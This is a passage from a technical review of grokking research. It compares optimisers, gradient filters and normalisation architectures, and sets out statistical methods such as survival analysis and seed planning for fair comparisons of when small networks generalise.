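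After the researchers added a form of normalisation to the network, all four new runs collapsed at around step 15,000 even though the loss was computed accurately. This time, updates to the embeddings caused the collapse. An optimiser's stability after grokking therefore depends partly on the architecture.

### Amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, tried to shorten the delay by changing the gradient before it reaches the optimiser. They assume that the part of the gradient that varies quickly from step to step drives memorisation, and that the slowly varying part drives generalisation. Their method adds an average of recent gradients, $\bar g_t$, to the current one:

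$$\hat g_t = g_t + c\,\bar g_t.$$

The best version averaged the last 100 gradients and used $c = 5$. A component of the gradient that stays constant becomes six times larger, while one that flips sign at every step hardly changes. A second version uses a running average instead, so it stores one extra copy of the parameters rather than 100.

They tested the method on multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer Transformer.

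| Method | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered gradient | 39,890 | 1 |
| Slow part added from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Slow part added after step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Slow part alone after step 500 | did not converge | – |
| Slow part added, weight decay 0.01 | about 790 | 50.5 |

Training with the slow part alone fails, which is evidence against a clean division into a memorising and a generalising component. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network needs both parts.

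The reported speed-up of more than 50 times compares a run with both the filter and weight decay to a baseline with neither. The filter alone gives a 13.6-fold speed-up, and adding weight decay multiplies that by another 3.7. With the same weight decay but no filter, training became unstable. Lee and colleagues searched 28 combinations of $c$ and window length for the filter but report no comparable search for the baseline.

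That baseline was slow compared with later experiments. Without a filter, Truong and colleagues' Transformers reached 99% on the same task in 3,920 steps with AdamW and λ = 1, and Wang's reached 95% in 2,250. Lee and colleagues' fastest result is about three to five times as fast as these runs, rather than the 50 times measured against their own baseline. The networks and training sets differ, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much the filter adds to a reasonably tuned optimiser.

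*NeuralGrok* (2025) replaces the fixed filter with a second, trained network that transforms the gradients. The gradient is computed on one part of the training set, and the second network learns to transform it so that the resulting step lowers the loss on another part. The second network is therefore trained with direct feedback on generalisation, which an ordinary optimiser lacks.

### How large the speed-ups are

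*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) reports the largest speed-up over Muon. Its optimiser, Go-MUON, uses statistics of each layer's inputs and gradients to rescale the momentum matrix before and after orthogonalisation. It then gives the update the norm that Muon's would have had, so the two optimisers differ mainly in the direction of their updates, which avoids the problem in Wang's experiment. On addition modulo 103, Go-MUON reached a sustained 99% test accuracy after 290 steps, compared with 2,320 for Muon. On addition modulo 107, Go-MUON took 220 steps and Muon took 4,520. Each figure comes from a single run, and one late dip in accuracy could greatly increase the number of steps recorded for Muon.

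The table compares the speed-ups. A value below 1 means that the first optimiser was slower.

| Study | Comparison | Speed-up | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tveit and colleagues | Muon and AdamW, several tasks | 1.5 | not reported |
| Wang | Muon and AdamW, first crossing, addition | 0.95 | best of three learning rates for each |
| Wang | Muon and AdamW, sustained, addition | 1.3 | best of three learning rates for each |
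| Wang | Muon and AdamW, first crossing, subtraction | 0.66 | none reported for this task |
| Janati and colleagues | Muon and AdamW, fastest single runs | 1.17 | both |
| Janati and colleagues | Muon and AdamW, medians of five runs | 1.54 | both, by different criteria |
| Lee and colleagues | Gradient filter and no filter | 13.6 | filter only |
| Che | Go-MUON and Muon | 8.0 and 20.5 | two learning rates for each |

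Janati and colleagues' two ratios differ partly because of how they chose the settings. For AdamW they took the fastest setting that remained stable after grokking. No Muon setting was stable, so for Muon they took the fastest one overall. The ratio of 1.54 therefore compares a stable AdamW setting with an unstable Muon one. The ratio of 1.17 compares the optimisers on equal terms but is based on only one run of each.

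When both Muon and AdamW had some tuning, the speed-ups in comparisons between them range from 0.95 to 1.54. In Wang's sweep, raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the time to first crossing by a factor of eight. On this evidence, an optimiser's settings affect the time to grokking more than the choice between AdamW and Muon does.

The choice of optimiser may matter more on harder problems. Janati and colleagues' ratio rose to nearly 5 when they halved the network's width, and also when they used a smaller modulus. With only 20% of the table for training, Muon still grokked but AdamW did not within the training budget, so the ratio was at least 6.6. They chose their main settings on 30% of the table, so AdamW might catch up if they retuned it for each case. If AdamW still lagged, the optimiser's effect would depend on the network's width and the amount of training data.

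## Can a change of architecture alone remove or prevent grokking?

A change of architecture alone can both remove and prevent grokking, at least in small Transformers and within the training budgets that researchers have tried. Singh et al. and Yildirim changed the internals of a one-layer Transformer and, in their main comparisons, kept AdamW, the learning rate and the weight decay the same. Some changes removed the delay, and others left a network that memorised its data without generalising. Most of the changes involve normalisation, which can partly replace weight decay, so it is debatable whether they are purely architectural.

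### The position of layer normalisation

Singh and colleagues trained their Transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 for 10,000 full-batch steps, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It weights each of the three tokens by comparing the token's key with the query of the final "=" token, then adds up the weighted values. The network adds the result to the "=" token's own vector and passes the sum to the MLP. Singh and colleagues put layer normalisation before different parts of this path.

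| Normalised inputs | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|
| MLP | fastest |
| MLP, queries, keys and values | slower than MLP alone |
| Values | much faster than no normalisation, slower than MLP alone |
| Queries, keys and values | slightly faster than no normalisation |
| None | slow |
| Queries and keys | did not generalise within 10,000 steps |

The pattern was similar in three-layer networks and with RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. In the main comparison, the embeddings developed clear waves in every network, and earlier in those that generalised earlier. The position of the normalisation therefore changed how soon the networks generalised, but apparently not the kind of solution they learned.

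Singh and colleagues suggest that the MLP memorises by using the length of its input vector as a shortcut. They tested this in a network without normalisation. At each step they recalculated the training loss after dividing the MLP's input by its length, without training on the result. The recalculated loss was much higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorising, and it fell when the network grokked. Normalising the MLP's input removes the shortcut, but normalising only the values removes just part of it, because the "=" token's own vector still affects the length.

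The test probably overstates how much the network relies on length. Dividing by the length also changes the typical size of the MLP's input, which can raise the loss even if differences in length carry no information. Rescaling every input to the average length would avoid this problem. The ranking of the placements is better evidence, because the two that act most directly on the MLP's input length sped up grokking a lot.

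The second mechanism concerns the attention weights $p_1, p_2, p_3$. Their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is zero when one token gets all the weight and reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.1, when all three get the same. The "=" token needs information from both numbers, so attention with very low entropy makes the task harder. Normalising only the queries' and keys' inputs lowered the entropy, and Singh and colleagues think this is why the network failed to generalise.

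Layer normalisation could lower the entropy by making the attention scores larger, which makes the attention weights more uneven. With its learned scale γ at 1, it gives a vector of 128 entries a length of √128, or about 11.3. If the embeddings start with a length near 1, the query and the key each become about 11.3 times larger, so the score, which is their product, becomes about 128 times larger.

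But a network with the same normalisation of queries and keys did grok when its values were normalised too, so normalising queries and keys doesn't prevent grokking by itself. Its effect depends on how another part of the architecture, the values, is treated. The network that failed might also have generalised if it had been trained for more than 10,000 steps.

### Activations of unit length

Yildirim went further and fixed the length of the vector that each token carries through the network. The design uses the projection

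$$\Pi(h) = \frac{h}{\max(\lVert h\rVert,\,10^{-12})},$$

which gives any vector a length of 1 unless it is almost exactly zero. The network applies it before each layer and after each addition:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = \Pi\big(h + \mathrm{Attention}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = \Pi\big(h_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(h_{\text{mid}})\big).$$

Layer normalisation can undo its own rescaling through γ, but this projection has no learned parameters. The output layer is also bounded. If $w_c$ is the row of output weights for answer $c$, the score for that answer is

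$$z_c = \tau\,\frac{h_{\text{out}}\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert}, \qquad \tau = 10.$$

Every score therefore lies between −10 and 10. With 113 possible answers, the cross-entropy loss can't fall below about 0.005. The network therefore can't keep lowering its loss by inflating its scores, and it avoids the rounding errors that inflated scores cause.

Yildirim trained these networks on 30% of the possible examples of addition modulo 113, with ten seeds per setting. The table gives the mean training step at which they grokked.

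| Network | λ | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1 | 54,160 ± 13,490 | 7,800 ± 1,095 |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 51,240 ± 11,200 | 7,300 ± 925 |
| Unit length | 1 | 2,400 ± 353 | 1,560 ± 853 |
| Unit length | 0 | 2,480 ± 464 | 820 ± 199 |

All 80 runs reached full test accuracy. In the unit-length networks, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no grokking delay.

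At η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the change of architecture made the network 23 times as fast, while raising the learning rate sixfold made the network with layer normalisation 7 times as fast. Architecture therefore had the larger effect at the low learning rate. But its effect depended on the learning rate, and at η = 0.0006 and λ = 1 the same change made the network only 5 times as fast.

The unit-length network also generalised too early for weight decay to have had much effect. At η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the decay time, 1/(ηλ), is 10,000 steps, so decay alone shrinks a weight by about 21% in 2,400 steps. Removing the decay made almost no difference. The network with layer normalisation took about five decay times to generalise at both learning rates.

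The factor of 23 combines the effects of the projection and the bounded output layer. For multiplication, Yildirim gave the baselines the bounded output layer too. The network with layer normalisation then took 28,220 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, and the unit-length network took 2,320, a factor of 12. Multiplication is nearly the same task as addition for these networks, so the projection probably accounts for most of the factor of 23, and the output layer for a factor of about two.

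### Which parts of the design matter?

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, took the design apart more systematically. They switched four things on and off separately: the projection, the normalisation of the output rows $w_c$, the multiplier τ (10 or 1) and weight decay (λ = 1 or 0). Each of the 16 combinations had ten seeds, a learning rate of 0.0006 and up to 50,000 steps. Their networks had no layer normalisation. These are the mean steps to 95% test accuracy with λ = 1:

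| Output rows | τ | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| Free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Normalised | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Normalised | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

The projection sped up grokking by a factor of 8 to 37. The true factor in the first row is larger than 9.8 because eight of the runs without projection never finished. But none of the projected networks grokked when they had free output rows and no weight decay.

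The fastest combination kept every score between −1 and 1, so its loss could not fall below about 3.7, compared with 4.7 for blind guessing. A network can therefore learn the whole addition table while its training loss stays high. Preventing it from lowering the loss by increasing its scores may even help.

Hampton and colleagues caution that the projection changes the size of the scores as well as the geometry, so the factorial experiment can't separate the two effects. When they varied τ from 1 to 10 in a projected network, the mean time stayed between 580 and 820 steps. Score size therefore had little effect within that range, but networks without projection may have had scores well outside it.

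They also tested the full design on five new splits of the data, with some of the embeddings starting as waves. With one layer, all 25 runs grokked, after an average of 768 steps, while only 8 of 25 baseline runs grokked within 50,000 steps. With two layers, every run of both networks grokked, and the design was about 11 times as fast. But at the end of training, only 20 of its 25 two-layer runs were above 95% test accuracy, compared with 23 for the baseline. In a separate experiment, the design failed in every run at 10, 11, 12 and 16 layers, where baseline networks still grokked. Its advantage therefore depends on depth, although these runs don't show whether the projection causes the failures.

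### Uniform attention

Yildirim's other change fixes the attention weights and leaves vector lengths free. It sets all attention scores to zero, so each of the three tokens gets a weight of one third. With layer normalisation and λ = 1, all ten of these networks reached 100% test accuracy within 20,000 steps. In Yildirim's example run, training and test accuracy rose together.

This comparison is less controlled than the one with unit-length vectors. Yildirim also changed AdamW's β₂ from 0.999 to 0.98 and reported the highest accuracy reached instead of the time to generalise. The change in β₂ can't be the whole explanation, since Singh and colleagues used 0.98 with ordinary attention and still saw a delay. Hampton and colleagues also found that uniform attention sped up their baseline.

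Yildirim argues that learned attention lets the network memorise particular pairs. Another explanation is that uniform attention gives the network more usable data, as adding the embeddings does for Manir and Rupa's MLP. With equal weights, the sum of the values is nearly the same for (a, b) and (b, a), so the network in effect trains on about 51% of the table instead of 30%. Training an ordinary network on both orders of each pair would help show how much of the effect comes from the extra data.

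### A task on which the design fails

Yildirim then tried composing permutations. The group S₅ contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the network must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing two others in turn. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The training set held 4,320 of the 14,400 pairs. No network had generalised within 100,000 steps at the earlier learning rates, so Yildirim raised the learning rate η to 0.001.

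| Network | λ | Grokked with learned attention | Mean peak test accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1 | 8 of 10, after 39,900 steps | 99.1% |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 8 of 10, after 38,250 steps | 99.7% |
| Unit length | 1 | 0 of 10 | 2.8% |
| Unit length | 0 | 0 of 10 | 2.4% |

The unit-length networks failed to generalise in all ten runs at each λ, while each baseline failed in two of ten. If architecture made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. The unit-length networks with learned attention fitted all their training data, but their test accuracy stayed near chance. The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay were the same, so in these runs architecture determined whether the networks generalised within 100,000 steps.

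The results with uniform attention show that learned attention isn't essential for this task. A network that ignored order could get at most about 53% of all pairs right, because only 840 of the 14,400 pairs give the same result in either order. The baselines did far better, so they must have recovered the order in some other way. Normalisation probably helps, since it acts on the sum of the token and position embeddings, which makes the token's contribution depend slightly on its position.

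Yildirim concludes that a spherical network suits addition because the solution uses circles, whereas solutions for S₅ have a different structure. Hampton and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. With the full design, only one of ten networks grokked subtraction modulo 113 and none of ten grokked addition modulo 59, though both tasks have circular solutions. These failures may have other causes, since subtraction had no matched baseline and the smaller addition table provides only about 1,000 training pairs. But the design may simply be fragile outside the settings where it first worked. Yildirim didn't test other values of τ on S₅, or the projection without the bounded output layer, so it is unclear which part of the design prevents generalisation there.

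### Do these changes act through the parameter norm?

Yildirim connects the results on addition to the Norm-Separation Delay Law, which relates the delay between memorisation and generalisation to the gap between the parameter norms at memorisation and after grokking. If the unit-length design prevents memorising solutions with a large norm, weight decay has no gap to close and there is no delay. On this view, architecture affects the delay through the norm, as weight decay does, and isn't a separate cause.

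However, the projection fixes only the length of the activations, and the parameter norm can grow without changing that length. If all the embeddings, including the positional ones, become ten times larger, the first projection cancels the change completely. Yildirim reports no parameter norms, so nobody has checked whether the gap disappears. Truong and colleagues' theorem about the gap also assumes λ > 0, so it can't explain why the design works equally well at λ = 0.

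The results on S₅ are even harder to reconcile with this view. The unit-length networks memorised their data perfectly, so limiting the length of activations doesn't prevent memorisation. Yildirim suggests that generalising solutions for S₅ may not have a smaller norm than memorising ones. But the baselines generalised late on S₅ under weight decay, and according to Truong and colleagues' theorem, that is possible only if the norm falls. If the theorem holds, generalising solutions for S₅ must have a smaller norm, and a design that removes this difference should have helped.

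Uniform attention is also a problem for this view, because it doesn't force the parameters or activations to have a smaller norm. The norm might still stay low because the network never memorises, but then the low norm would be a result of early generalisation and couldn't explain it. A more direct explanation is that the network shares what it learns between (a, b) and (b, a). This also predicts Yildirim's finding that uniform attention brings no meaningful speed-up on S₅, where order matters.

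The norm does have a large effect in networks without normalisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes experiments that held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of its value when an unrestricted network groks. These are the median steps to 90% test accuracy:

| Held norm, relative to the unrestricted network | MLP | One-layer attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
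| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Every run in the table grokked. The time to grok grows roughly as $e^{\alpha\rho}$, where ρ is the relative norm and α is about 7.4 for the MLP and 15.5 for the attention network. A 35% increase in the norm lengthened the attention network's time a hundredfold, more than any change of architecture described here. But architecture also determined how sensitive the network was to its norm. A run of 30,000 steps would have ended before the slowest attention networks grokked, so the failure with normalised queries and keys may also have been only a delay.

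Adding layer normalisation to the attention network largely removed this sensitivity. Holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value then delayed grokking at most about twofold. The total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as the amount of training data changed, compared with 1–2% for the MLP. Only the norm of the output layer, which comes after the last normalisation, stayed nearly constant.

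Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, reports that the same change also affects how far a network has compressed its embeddings when it groks. As training continues, the embeddings come to rely on fewer independent directions. An attention network without layer normalisation had completed 87% of this compression when it grokked, and adding only layer normalisation reduced the figure to 25%.

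More plausibly, weight decay and normalisation both act on the scale of the activations. Smaller weights usually produce smaller activations, and normalisation fixes the size of the activations directly. This would explain why normalising the MLP's input speeds up grokking, and perhaps why the unit-length network is so fast on addition. It doesn't explain the failure on S₅, the effect of uniform attention or the harm done by normalising only queries and keys.

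### Is normalisation architecture or regularisation?

Normalisation is architecture in the sense that it is part of the function that turns parameters into answers, stays in the network after training, and can limit what the network can compute, as with the bounded scores. But it can also restrain the growth of the network's outputs, which is one of the main functions of a regulariser.

In Hampton and colleagues' factorial experiment, normalising the output rows, nominally a change of architecture, could replace weight decay in producing grokking. Projected networks with τ = 10 grokked after 2,760 steps with weight decay and free output rows, and after 1,240 steps with normalised output rows and no weight decay. No run grokked without at least one of the two.

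Normalisation also changes what weight decay does. Suppose that multiplying some weights θ by a positive number $c$ leaves the network's output, and therefore its loss, unchanged. Then

$$L(c\theta) = L(\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(c\theta) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Halving these weights doubles their gradient. A plain gradient step is then twice as long and acts on a vector half as long, so it changes the direction of the weights about four times as much. Under AdamW, whose step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, the direction changes about twice as much. Weight decay on these weights therefore acts like a gradual increase in the learning rate and doesn't directly make the function simpler. *Position* (2025) proves that training a scale-invariant network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay matches training with an exponentially rising learning rate and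 a suitably adjusted decay. Yildirim uses the same idea to explain why weight decay made the unit-length network slower and less consistent at η = 0.0006.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) extends this argument to networks without layer normalisation. A learning rate of 0.01 led to grokking where 0.001 did not, and the learning rate mattered more than weight decay. The paper attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, meaning the size of updates relative to the weights, rather than to the norm alone. The experiments that held the norm fixed suggest instead that the norm matters more. In the MLP, increasing the learning rate eightfold made grokking 1.7 to 3.2 times faster, while raising the fixed norm by about 50% made it 19 times slower. So even without normalisation, it isn't settled whether weight decay works mainly as a regulariser or as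 part of the optimiser.

If normalisation counts as architecture, then architecture is not always secondary to regularisation and optimisation. Changing the architecture at fixed η and λ made a Transformer generalise 23 times as fast on addition, and in another such comparison the change determined whether it generalised on S₅ at all.

If normalisation counts as regularisation, these results are evidence that regularisation matters, but Manir and Rupa's case is weaker. Their Transformer has layer normalisation and the MLP they compare it with does not, so by this definition they changed the type of regularisation along with the architecture. A small difference between the two networks therefore can't show that architecture matters little.

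Uniform attention is harder to reclassify as regularisation, because it limits no norm and changes only how the network combines its tokens. It does restrict what the network can learn, but so does every choice of architecture. If that were enough to count as regularisation, the question of whether architecture or regularisation determines grokking would lose its meaning.

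## How should a fair comparison be run and measured?

In a fair comparison, researchers tune each combination of architecture and optimiser separately, test it on seeds not used for tuning, and keep failed runs in the analysis. Grokking studies have met some of these standards, but few have met all of them. Manir and Rupa's depth experiment shows that changing only how failed runs are treated can reverse a result.

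### Failed runs

They trained five networks at each depth for up to 400,000 steps. One run at depth 2 and two at depth 8 had memorised by step 2,000 but never reached 99% test accuracy, so their delays are longer than 398,000 steps. These are all the delays, in thousands of steps:

| Network | Delays | Mean of successful runs | Median of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 20, 26, 32, 210, over 398 | 72 | 32 |
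| Depth 8 | 24, 28, 48, over 398, over 398 | 33 | 48 |

Depth 8 is more than twice as fast as depth 2 by the mean, but takes 1.5 times as long by the median. The mean leaves out the failed runs, which are the slowest one at depth 2 and the slowest two at depth 8, so it favours the network that fails more often. The median can include them because we only need to know that they took longer than the middle run.

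Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. Their remedy is survival analysis, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, presents its three standard tools. The first, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the share of runs that have not yet grokked after a delay of $t$ steps:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

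where $d_i$ runs grok at delay $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs were still under observation just before. If every run has the same budget, this is simply the share that has not grokked. The formula matters when budgets differ, and Manir and Rupa's range from 400,000 to 800,000 steps. Suppose one of the depth-8 failures had stopped at a delay of 40,000. Only two runs would then remain when the third success came at 48,000, and the estimate would be 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%. The stopped run counts for as long as it lasted and then drops out, without counting as a success or a permanent failure.

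The second tool, the log-rank test, compares two such curves. At each success, it calculates how many successes to expect in each group if the curves were the same. Depth 2 had 4 successes against a total of 3.3 expected, which gives a p-value of about 0.58, so the data support neither ranking.

The third, the Cox model, estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a run groks at the next step, given that it hasn't yet. It assumes that this change is the same throughout training, which looks wrong for Manir and Rupa's first comparison, where Transformers were both the fastest and the slowest to grok. A model of the log delay that gives each network its own spread would suit these data better. It can still use the failures. A run that grokked after $t_i$ steps contributes the probability density $f(t_i)$, and a run that stopped at $c_i$ contributes the probability $S(c_i)$ of taking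 longer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \prod_{\text{grokked}} f(t_i)\;\prod_{\text{not grokked}} S(c_i).$$

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a survival model to 356 MLPs trained with AdamW, 59 of which had not grokked after 150,000 steps. But the main results come from an ordinary regression on the 297 that had. In that regression, the time to grokking falls with weight decay as $\lambda^{-0.64}$, a weaker dependence than the inverse law predicts. Excluding the failed runs may explain part of the difference. More than 40% of the runs at λ = 0.1 failed, and leaving them out makes grokking under weak decay look faster than it is. Kataria reports that the survival model gives effects with the same signs, but that doesn't show how large the effects are.

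### Never memorised, never generalised, or not yet

The grokking delay starts at memorisation, so a run that never memorises has no delay. Recording it as a very long delay would mistake a failure to fit the data for slow generalisation. Manir and Rupa separate failure to memorise from failure to generalise in their weight-decay sweep for the MLP, but use one label, "did not grok", for both in their depth results. That made it easier to misread the depth-4 result as a failure to generalise.

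Song and Ye wrote down rules for every case. If a run reaches the test threshold before the training threshold, its delay is zero. If it never reaches the test threshold, they call it unresolved and count it neither as grokking nor as immediate generalisation. Of their 17,360 runs, 370 were unresolved, and 369 of those had not reached the training threshold either. Only one had memorised without generalising, so a single count of 370 failures would have been very misleading.

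Some runs that appear to fail would grok with more training. Kataria conjectures that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts, although many runs below that value grokked within the budget. The delay for Manir and Rupa's Transformer averaged well over 150,000 steps at λ = 0.1, so Kataria's budget would have cut off many such runs. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* likewise attributes the apparent failure to grok at high norms to a limited budget. Setting the budget as a multiple of the decay time, 1/(ηλ), would at least give weakly and strongly regularised networks comparable chances to grok.

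### Thresholds and measurement spacing

Manir and Rupa's example network levelled off at 99.35% test accuracy, or about 49 errors on 7,527 pairs. Their 99% threshold allows 75 errors, so a network that levelled off at 80 would count as a failure, just like one stuck at 20% accuracy. Reporting each failed run's final accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

The threshold also affects estimates of how much a factor matters. When Kataria raised it from 85% to 99%, the number of successful runs fell from 301 to 287, and the estimated effect shrank by an eighth for training fraction and by a third for network width. In Ootani's tiny Transformer, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowered the success rate at the best weight decay from 90% to 70%, but the same weight decay remained best. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* uses two thresholds. It counts a run as grokking if accuracy holds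 at 98% for three evaluations, but records the time when accuracy first reached 90%. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported the times at which accuracy reaches 90%, 95% and 99%, as well as the time from which it stays above the threshold, which can affect how optimisers rank.

The start of the delay also needs to be measured carefully. Song and Ye measured training accuracy during each pass through the data, with dropout (which randomly switches off units) active. When they instead measured it after each pass, with dropout off, networks appeared to memorise random answers 2 to 14 times sooner. Measuring with dropout active would therefore shift the apparent start of the delay by different amounts in two architectures with different dropout.

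Evaluating a network only at intervals adds a rounding error to the recorded times of memorisation and grokking. Manir and Rupa report one run twice, with the same network, settings and seed. In one report the network memorises at step 1,000 and groks at 33,000; in the other, at 2,000 and 34,000. Evaluations every 2,000 steps would explain the second pair, because each event is recorded at the next evaluation. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this interval censoring, which means that the event is known only to have happened between two observations. Both ends of the delay have this uncertainty, so with evaluations every 2,000 steps, a recorded delay of 30,000 steps could be anything from 28,000 to 32,000.

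An error of 7% matters little next to the variation between seeds, but evaluating every 2,000 steps would be useless for networks that grok within 1,000 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* instead uses a geometric grid, where the step number grows by a constant ratio from one evaluation to the next. If it grows by 5% each time, about 170 evaluations cover steps 100 to 400,000, fewer than the 200 needed when evaluating every 2,000 steps.

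### The training fraction

Kataria varied the training fraction from 30% to 97% and found that the time to grokking falls roughly as its square (the exponent is −2.04). Halving the data then makes grokking take about four times as long. This puts a rough size on a flaw in Manir and Rupa's comparison. Their MLP adds its two embeddings, so a training set with 20% of the pairs is worth 36% to it. If Kataria's exponent applied, the extra data would speed up the MLP by a factor of

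$$\left(\frac{0.36}{0.20}\right)^{2.04} \approx 3.3.$$

That is larger than any gap Manir and Rupa report between the two networks. The exponent comes from networks trained with a different optimiser and more data, so 3.3 is only a rough estimate, but the advantage is too large to ignore. Researchers could remove it by always putting (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, so that both networks train on both orders.

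A fair comparison should use more than one training-data fraction, because the effects of other factors depend on it. In Kataria's fit, weight decay matters less when data are plentiful. A ratio between architectures measured with 20% of the data used for training may not hold at 40%.

### How many seeds?

Delays vary by ratios, so the natural outcome is the logarithm of the delay. Suppose that one network takes $r$ times as long as the other, and that their log delays have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. To detect the gap 80% of the time at the usual 5% level, each network needs about

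$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{(\ln r)^2}$$

runs. The delays in Manir and Rupa's first comparison give standard deviations of 0.45 for the Transformer and 0.12 for the MLP. For a gap of 1.2 times, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.45^2 + 0.12^2)}{0.182^2} \approx 51.$$

For a gap of 1.9 times, the calculation gives only four seeds, or five to six after allowing for the extra uncertainty of testing so few runs. A comparison with five seeds can therefore detect a gap of about twofold, but it is nearly useless for showing that two architectures are equally fast.

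The Transformer's standard deviation is uncertain. The multiplication runs also give 0.45, but all ten runs together only place it between about 0.3 and 0.9, so detecting a 1.2-fold gap could take from 25 to 180 seeds. A sensible plan would start with a pilot to measure the spread. If the Transformer really is that much more variable, it should also get more of the runs, since 60 Transformers and 16 MLPs would measure the gap as precisely as 51 of each.

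Other settings are less noisy. With the 20% variation that Truong and colleagues report, 19 runs per network would be enough. Kataria's MLPs typically varied by only 8% under AdamW. This suggests that AdamW alone doesn't produce the scatter in Manir and Rupa's Transformers, though Kataria also used more data.

Measuring success rates takes even more runs than measuring delays. Ootani estimates that ten seeds leave an uncertainty of 15 to 30 percentage points either way. In an early comparison, the success rate was 95% on a CPU and 45% on a GPU, but over 100 seeds the rates were 86% and 85%. Ootani used the same seeds on both devices, so each pair of runs shared its data split, batch order and starting weights. Different architectures can't share starting weights, but giving them the same data splits removes one source of noise.

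The number of seeds also affects conclusions about where grokking begins. Song and Ye call a network size consistently grokking only if every seed shows a delay. Using five seeds instead of ten would have changed that classification for 76 of 1,736 combinations of size and modulus.

### Deciding the rules in advance

Researchers who choose the threshold, the budget and the main comparison after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick the ones that favour their conclusion. Preregistration guards against this by having them record these choices beforehand.

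Wang preregistered a 95% threshold and two main comparisons between optimisers, and corrected for the number of tests. The registered measure did not account for later drops below the threshold, so Wang also reported sustained crossing times. Because the original measure was preregistered, readers can see that the second was added afterwards.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, put its metrics, thresholds and predictions in version control before anyone had seen the data they concerned. A public ledger records whether each prediction passed, failed or could not be scored. The study also trained three replication seeds and left them unexamined for later tests. Holding back seeds in this way would have helped Manir and Rupa, whose best three-run mean for the Transformer more than doubled when they ran five seeds.

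A preregistered plan is useful only if researchers follow it. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) lists its departures from its preregistration, including networks saved at the wrong points in training, controls that were never run and a missing power calibration. It therefore describes itself as exploratory rather than confirmatory.

### The missing experiment

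Verma came close to a fair comparison of architectures by giving the MLP, the LSTM and Mamba a grid of seven weight decays each, with ten seeds per value. But all the networks used AdamW at one learning rate. Kataria crossed learning rate, weight decay, width, training fraction and task, but for MLPs under AdamW only. The experiment that would answer the question combines these designs and adds a second optimiser:

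| | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | own grid of η and λ | own grid of η and λ |
| Transformer | own grid of η and λ | own grid of η and λ |

The grid needs to vary both the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, because the learning-rate sweep by Truong and colleagues showed that the product ηλ doesn't capture all of their effects. Each cell also needs its own range of λ, since values that suit AdamW stop SGD from fitting the data.

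A first round of tuning could cover five learning rates and six weight decays, each about three times the last, with two seeds at each of the 30 settings, for 60 runs. If the best setting lies at the edge of this grid, the grid has to be extended. The grid is also too coarse to find the MLP's optimum, which lies within a factor of two of settings that fail completely, so a second round could try ten settings around the best one with three new seeds each. Without an extension, the two rounds take 90 runs per cell, and every cell gets the same tuning effort. The final comparison uses 50 fresh seeds per cell, each with its own data split.

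The tasks should differ by more than a renaming of symbols. Addition modulo 97 and the composition of permutations would be a better pair than addition and multiplication, which differ only in that way. The MLP would need its two input embeddings concatenated, because a network that adds them cannot learn a task in which order matters. The two networks should also have similar numbers of parameters.

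The main outcome would be the log delay, with failed runs treated as censored observations. A zero delay has no logarithm, so the analysis also needs the log of the total time to grokking, which would show whether a network without a delay generalises early or memorises late. If the spreads under both optimisers matched those in Manir and Rupa's first comparison, 50 seeds per cell would detect an average gap between architectures of about 1.14 times. An interaction would be harder to detect, because the architecture gap under one optimiser would have to be about 1.3 times the gap under the other.

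A fair comparison needs only modest compute. Manir and Rupa's smallest MLP took 611 seconds for 400,000 steps on a laptop GPU. Their ten-run comparison of MLPs and Transformers took about 65 minutes on another GPU, or six and a half minutes per run, so 611 seconds is a reasonable guess for a run of either network.

| Version | Runs | GPU time at 611 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, one training fraction | 4 × (90 + 50) = 560 | 95 hours |
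| Two tasks, three fractions each | 6 × 560 = 3,360 | 570 hours |

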